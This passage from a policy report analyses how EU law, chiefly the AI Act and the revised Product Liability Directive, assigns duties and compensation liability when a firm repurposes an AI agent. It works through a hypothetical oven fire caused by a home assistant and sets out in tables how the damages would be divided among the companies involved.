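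Uuk also summarises an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders. Three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urge the leaders to ensure full enforcement of the rules. They want the Commission's information requests to be followed by stronger steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, which they want the EU to be able to verify. The objection is sound, because the Commission has so far mainly asked companies to describe incidents they already knew about. An employer's office assistant that disadvantages applicants unnoticed would be unlikely to appear in the answers.

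### One duty-holder before supply, shared duties afterwards

Meyers and colleagues propose that one company should have the main responsibility before supply, so that the developer, the small firm and the marketplace don't each carry out the same assessment. After supply, fixed roles would matter less, and every company in the chain would have to make sure that it and the others had the information they needed to meet their obligations and resolve incidents quickly. This proposal is part of what they call "value-chain neutrality", the principle that the law should not favour one way of organising the supply of AI without a good reason, such as clear accountability.

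This would help in the case of the part-time applicants. The employer would inform the small firm, the firm would inform the developer, and the developer would warn others that use the model. A company whose staff had gradually started using the agent to compare candidates could also pass on a warning before anyone had settled whether the company was a provider.

Meyers and colleagues also want a common database of AI incidents. They cite the catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability a unique identifier, and a US system that the aviation industry uses to share safety information. Companies would have time to fix a fault before its details became public, and clear rules would let competitors exchange information without breaching competition law.

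The main weakness is that a duty shared by everyone is easy to neglect. If four vendors hear that a hospital's alarms are unreliable, each may assume that another is dealing with it. An authority would also struggle to penalise a company for withholding necessary information if no rule specified what was necessary. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that the Act doesn't specify what happens when a company fails to share information, and call for clearer enforcement and a way to settle disputes. Amazon and Microsoft supported their project, and large companies can cope with open-ended duties more easily than a small recruitment firm. But the proposal could also give new duties to the platforms on which Amazon and Microsoft offer other developers' models.

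Their approach would work better if one company, the provider, also stayed responsible for correcting the fault after supply, and everyone else had a few definite duties to support it. Anyone who repurposes an agent would have to tell its original provider, and anyone who learns of a serious incident would have to tell their own suppliers and business customers by a fixed deadline. Meyers and colleagues leave room for such rules, since they accept that the law may still give particular companies specific duties. The rules would close most of the gaps in the path from the recruiter to the model developer, but they would not help if the employer never checks the shortlists or a private user tells nobody what went wrong.

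## Who pays if a repurposed agent causes harm?

When a firm repurposes an agent for a high-risk use, the AI Act makes that firm the provider in place of the original one. Under compensation law, the firm becomes one of the companies that may have to pay for harm, and the developer often remains one too. The main rules are in the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (European Parliament and Council, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that it was careless.

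### Software as a product

The General Product Safety Regulation leaves open whether stand-alone software is a product. For compensation, however, the directive treats software as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and it counts the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Mere information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. The seller of an agent that only gives bad advice might therefore argue that it supplied information, but this argument hardly works for an agent that operates equipment.

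The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), a summary of the final act. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. However, a substantially modified product counts as a new one, which starts a new ten-year period for claims. If the modification comes from an update or from an AI system's continuous learning, the product counts as new from the moment of the change. This rule suits agents whose behaviour drifts over time better than the Blue Guide's test, which requires somebody to supply the changed product.

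A directive needs national laws to take effect between private parties, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's overview, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and twelve other states as having drafts. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany has since finished too, with a law that parliament passed in October and that applies from 9 December. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Until Austria acts, a victim there can't rely on the directive against a company, although courts must interpret existing Austrian law in line with it as far as possible.

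### Several manufacturers for one agent

A firm that repurposes an agent can become its manufacturer by developing the new product, putting its own name on it, or substantially modifying somebody else's product and then supplying it. Whether a modification is substantial depends on product safety law or, where that law sets no threshold, on a test much like the Blue Guide's. A company that develops an agent for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a care home that builds an agent to schedule its residents' medicines could owe them compensation.

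The original developer can remain liable as the manufacturer of a component. The directive's definition of a component includes intangible items and digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The directive doesn't mention AI models by name, but a model that a firm rents over the internet probably qualifies. The component's manufacturer is liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective, unless the manufacturer proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the final product.

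The developer takes on more risk if it approves the modification, because an approved change is within its control. It then can't defend itself by arguing that the change introduced the defect after the developer supplied the agent. Making a connection technically possible, or failing to forbid it, does not count as approval. A developer that checks and approves its customers' products may therefore face more liability than one that never looks at them, which gives developers an unfortunate incentive not to check.

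The definition of control is also too broad. It covers any product for which the manufacturer can supply updates, and the developer of an online agent can nearly always do so. If courts read the definition literally, nobody else could modify such an agent outside the developer's control, and the rule on modifiers would never apply to it. It would be more sensible for a court to ask who made or approved the change.

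The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A firm that builds an exempt model into a commercial agent is liable for the model's defects, and the victim has no claim under the directive against the model's developer.

### An oven and a cancelled dinner

Suppose a firm turns the developer's office agent into a home assistant that reads a family's calendar and preheats the oven before dinner. The office agent sometimes treats cancelled appointments as still going ahead, which wastes a meeting room when it happens in an office. The home assistant makes the same mistake with a cancelled family dinner and heats the oven in an empty house. A plastic tray that the family keeps in the oven catches fire, and a woman who comes home burns her hands putting it out.

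| Loss | Amount | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment, lost earnings and pain | €40,000 | Yes, but pain only if national law compensates it |
| Damage to the kitchen | €15,000 | Yes |
| Recovering family photographs from a burnt drive | €5,000 | Yes |
| A laptop she uses only for work | €2,000 | No |
| Work files on the laptop | €3,000 | No |

She can therefore claim €60,000 of her €65,000 loss. The laptop would count if she also used it privately, but the files still would not. She would have no claim for the photographs if she could restore them from a backup for free.

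A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse caused by a lapse of concentration. Many people store trays in their ovens, so the firm should have made its assistant ask before switching the oven on. A warning in the instructions would not make an otherwise defective assistant safe.

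Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of connected products and an agent's ability to learn. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. This helps victims when an agent takes on a task that nobody chose. Under the AI Act, an authority would struggle to find anyone who had changed the agent's purpose, but a victim seeking compensation under the directive only has to show that the agent was defective and caused her injury.

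The case against the developer is less certain, because a product is defective only if it is unsafe, and a calendar mistake in an office is usually harmless. The developer would blame the firm's decision to connect the agent to an oven. If the developer offered a ready-made connection to household appliances, it should have foreseen this use, and a prohibition in its terms of service probably wouldn't protect it from liability. If it sold the agent only for email, calendars and documents, and the firm programmed the connection itself, the developer has a good chance of avoiding it.

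A modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect. This defence protects a bicycle shop that fits a motor if the bell falls off and injures someone. The firm could argue that it did not change the calendar function, but the defence is weak here because connecting the oven made a harmless error dangerous. The defence is also worded only for people who count as manufacturers because they modified a product. The firm is a manufacturer anyway, because it sells the assistant under its own name.

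The marketplace that listed the assistant will probably pay nothing. A distributor is liable only if the victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. A consumer platform that isn't a distributor is liable on the same terms, but only if an average consumer would think the product came from the platform or from a trader under its control. According to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026), Denmark proposes a stricter rule for distributors. Once a victim has proved the defect, the damage and the causal link, the distributor would have to prove it did not make the product dangerous. The blog questions whether the directive allows this, because it normally forbids stricter national rules.

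### Who recovers the money from whom

If the firm and the developer are both liable, each owes the woman the whole €60,000, though she can collect it only once. Whoever pays can then recover a share from the other under national law. Suppose a court attributes 60% of the damage to the firm, which left out a confirmation step, and 40% to the developer.

| Situation | The woman receives | The firm bears | The developer bears |
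|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay, and no contract limits recovery | €60,000 | €36,000 | €24,000 |
| The firm pays her, but its contract lets it recover only €6,000 from the developer | €60,000 | €54,000 | €6,000 |
| The firm has only €10,000 | €60,000 | €10,000 | €50,000 |
| The developer is not liable, and the firm has only €10,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 | €0 |

Joint liability matters most when the firm is nearly insolvent. If each company owed the woman only its own share, she would receive €10,000 from the firm and €24,000 from the developer. Under joint liability, she can recover the other €26,000 from the developer, which bears the risk that its business customer can't pay. This gives the developer a reason to care who builds on its agent, even where the AI Act doesn't require it to find out.

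Contracts can shift the cost between the companies but can't reduce what they owe the victim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on what the directive means for companies that sell agents, emphasises that none of them can use a contract clause against an injured person. The €6,000 limit in the second case would not protect the developer if the woman claimed from it directly. The developer would pay her €60,000, recover €36,000 from the firm and bear the remaining €24,000. A careful developer would therefore also require the firm to reimburse it for any such claim, although that promise is worth little if the firm has no money or insurance.

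Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in advance not to recover compensation from that company. This rule doesn't apply here because the small firm is building on a large developer's software. The rule might imply that large suppliers can't obtain the same waiver, but the directive doesn't state this, and the answer probably depends on national contract law.

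### Losses that fall outside the directive

The applicant whom the recruitment assistant rejected probably has no claim under the directive. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses on their own. She might have a claim if the rejection caused a medically recognised psychological injury, but she would struggle to show that the assistant was unsafe in this sense. Otherwise she must rely on discrimination or data protection law, and the most obvious defendant is the employer, not the companies that built the assistant. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that a court in the United States has allowed a claim that the vendor of a screening system acted as the employer's agent.

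A customer whose agent sends money to the wrong account has no claim under the directive either. ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. Companies can't claim for their own losses, so the directive would not help a business whose systems an agent broke into.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have filled part of this gap by making fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, including claims for discrimination in recruitment. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. The Green member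 Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

Kokalari's argument is weak on this point, because the AI Act imposes duties and fines but gives victims no right to compensation. Van Sparrentak's comparison doesn't identify the gap well either, because the Product Liability Directive already makes the manufacturer liable if an agent starts a fire as a charger might. New rules are needed for harm that doesn't injure anyone physically, and for harm that occurs before a product goes on sale. The existing directive doesn't make a manufacturer liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. Van Sparrentak does want a new law to cover testing and development, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir,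 2026) links the renewed debate to recent incidents involving agents, including during testing.

### Can liability make up for missing safety duties?

The home assistant isn't high-risk, so the AI Act doesn't require the firm or the developer to test whether it handles an oven safely. Both may still have to pay for the fire. Liability therefore gives them a financial reason to test the assistant, and it can do so even for dangerous uses that no legislator thought to list. A company also gains less by denying that it is the provider, because the victim can often claim from several companies.

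However, liability takes effect only after someone has suffered harm, and companies may give little weight to harm for which few victims claim compensation. Suppose the assistant causes one €60,000 fire a year among 100,000 households, or 60 cents of harm per household. If only one victim in five succeeds with a claim, the companies expect to pay 12 cents. A safeguard that prevents the fires for 30 cents per household a year would be worthwhile for society but not for the companies. A legal duty to install it would apply regardless of how many victims sue.

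The other difficulty is that victims must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, though the directive helps them considerably. If a claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because of an AI system's complexity, the victim only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the system works. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

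The woman should therefore succeed against the firm, because heating an oven for a cancelled dinner looks like an obvious malfunction. A claim against the developer is harder, because she needs evidence that its calendar function, rather than the firm's instructions, caused the mistake, and the firm may not have recorded what the agent read before it acted. Asking the agent would not fill that gap, since Reed and colleagues point out that a language model's plausible explanation of its reasoning need not be true. The lack of evidence matters most when the firm is insolvent and the developer is the only company able to pay.

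Blycha and colleagues think the problem is more general, because current technical systems can show that an agent existed and had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for what it did. They fear that courts will be unable to follow the evidence across companies, and propose registering agents and linking each one to a responsible person or company. They are promoting their own system, and they underestimate how much the directive's presumptions can help an injured person. But those presumptions are for victims, so a firm that has paid the woman and wants the developer to pay its share must probably prove its case under ordinary national law.

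It is also unclear how much help victims will get in practice. According to the Drug and Device Law Blog, countries are starting to differ on what counts as excessive difficulty. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. Companies fear that inconsistent national rules will bring more lawsuits, and victims would also benefit from knowing what they have to show.

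Liability is therefore a useful addition to safety duties but a poor replacement for them, partly because it works better when those duties exist. If a product can't keep logs that the law requires, a court must presume that the product is defective. No logging requirement covers the home assistant, so a firm that keeps few records may be better off than one that keeps good ones. Lawmakers could correct this by requiring basic logs from any agent that can operate appliances or delete files, whether or not it is high-risk. The logs would also give the developer and the firm evidence for dividing the cost between them.
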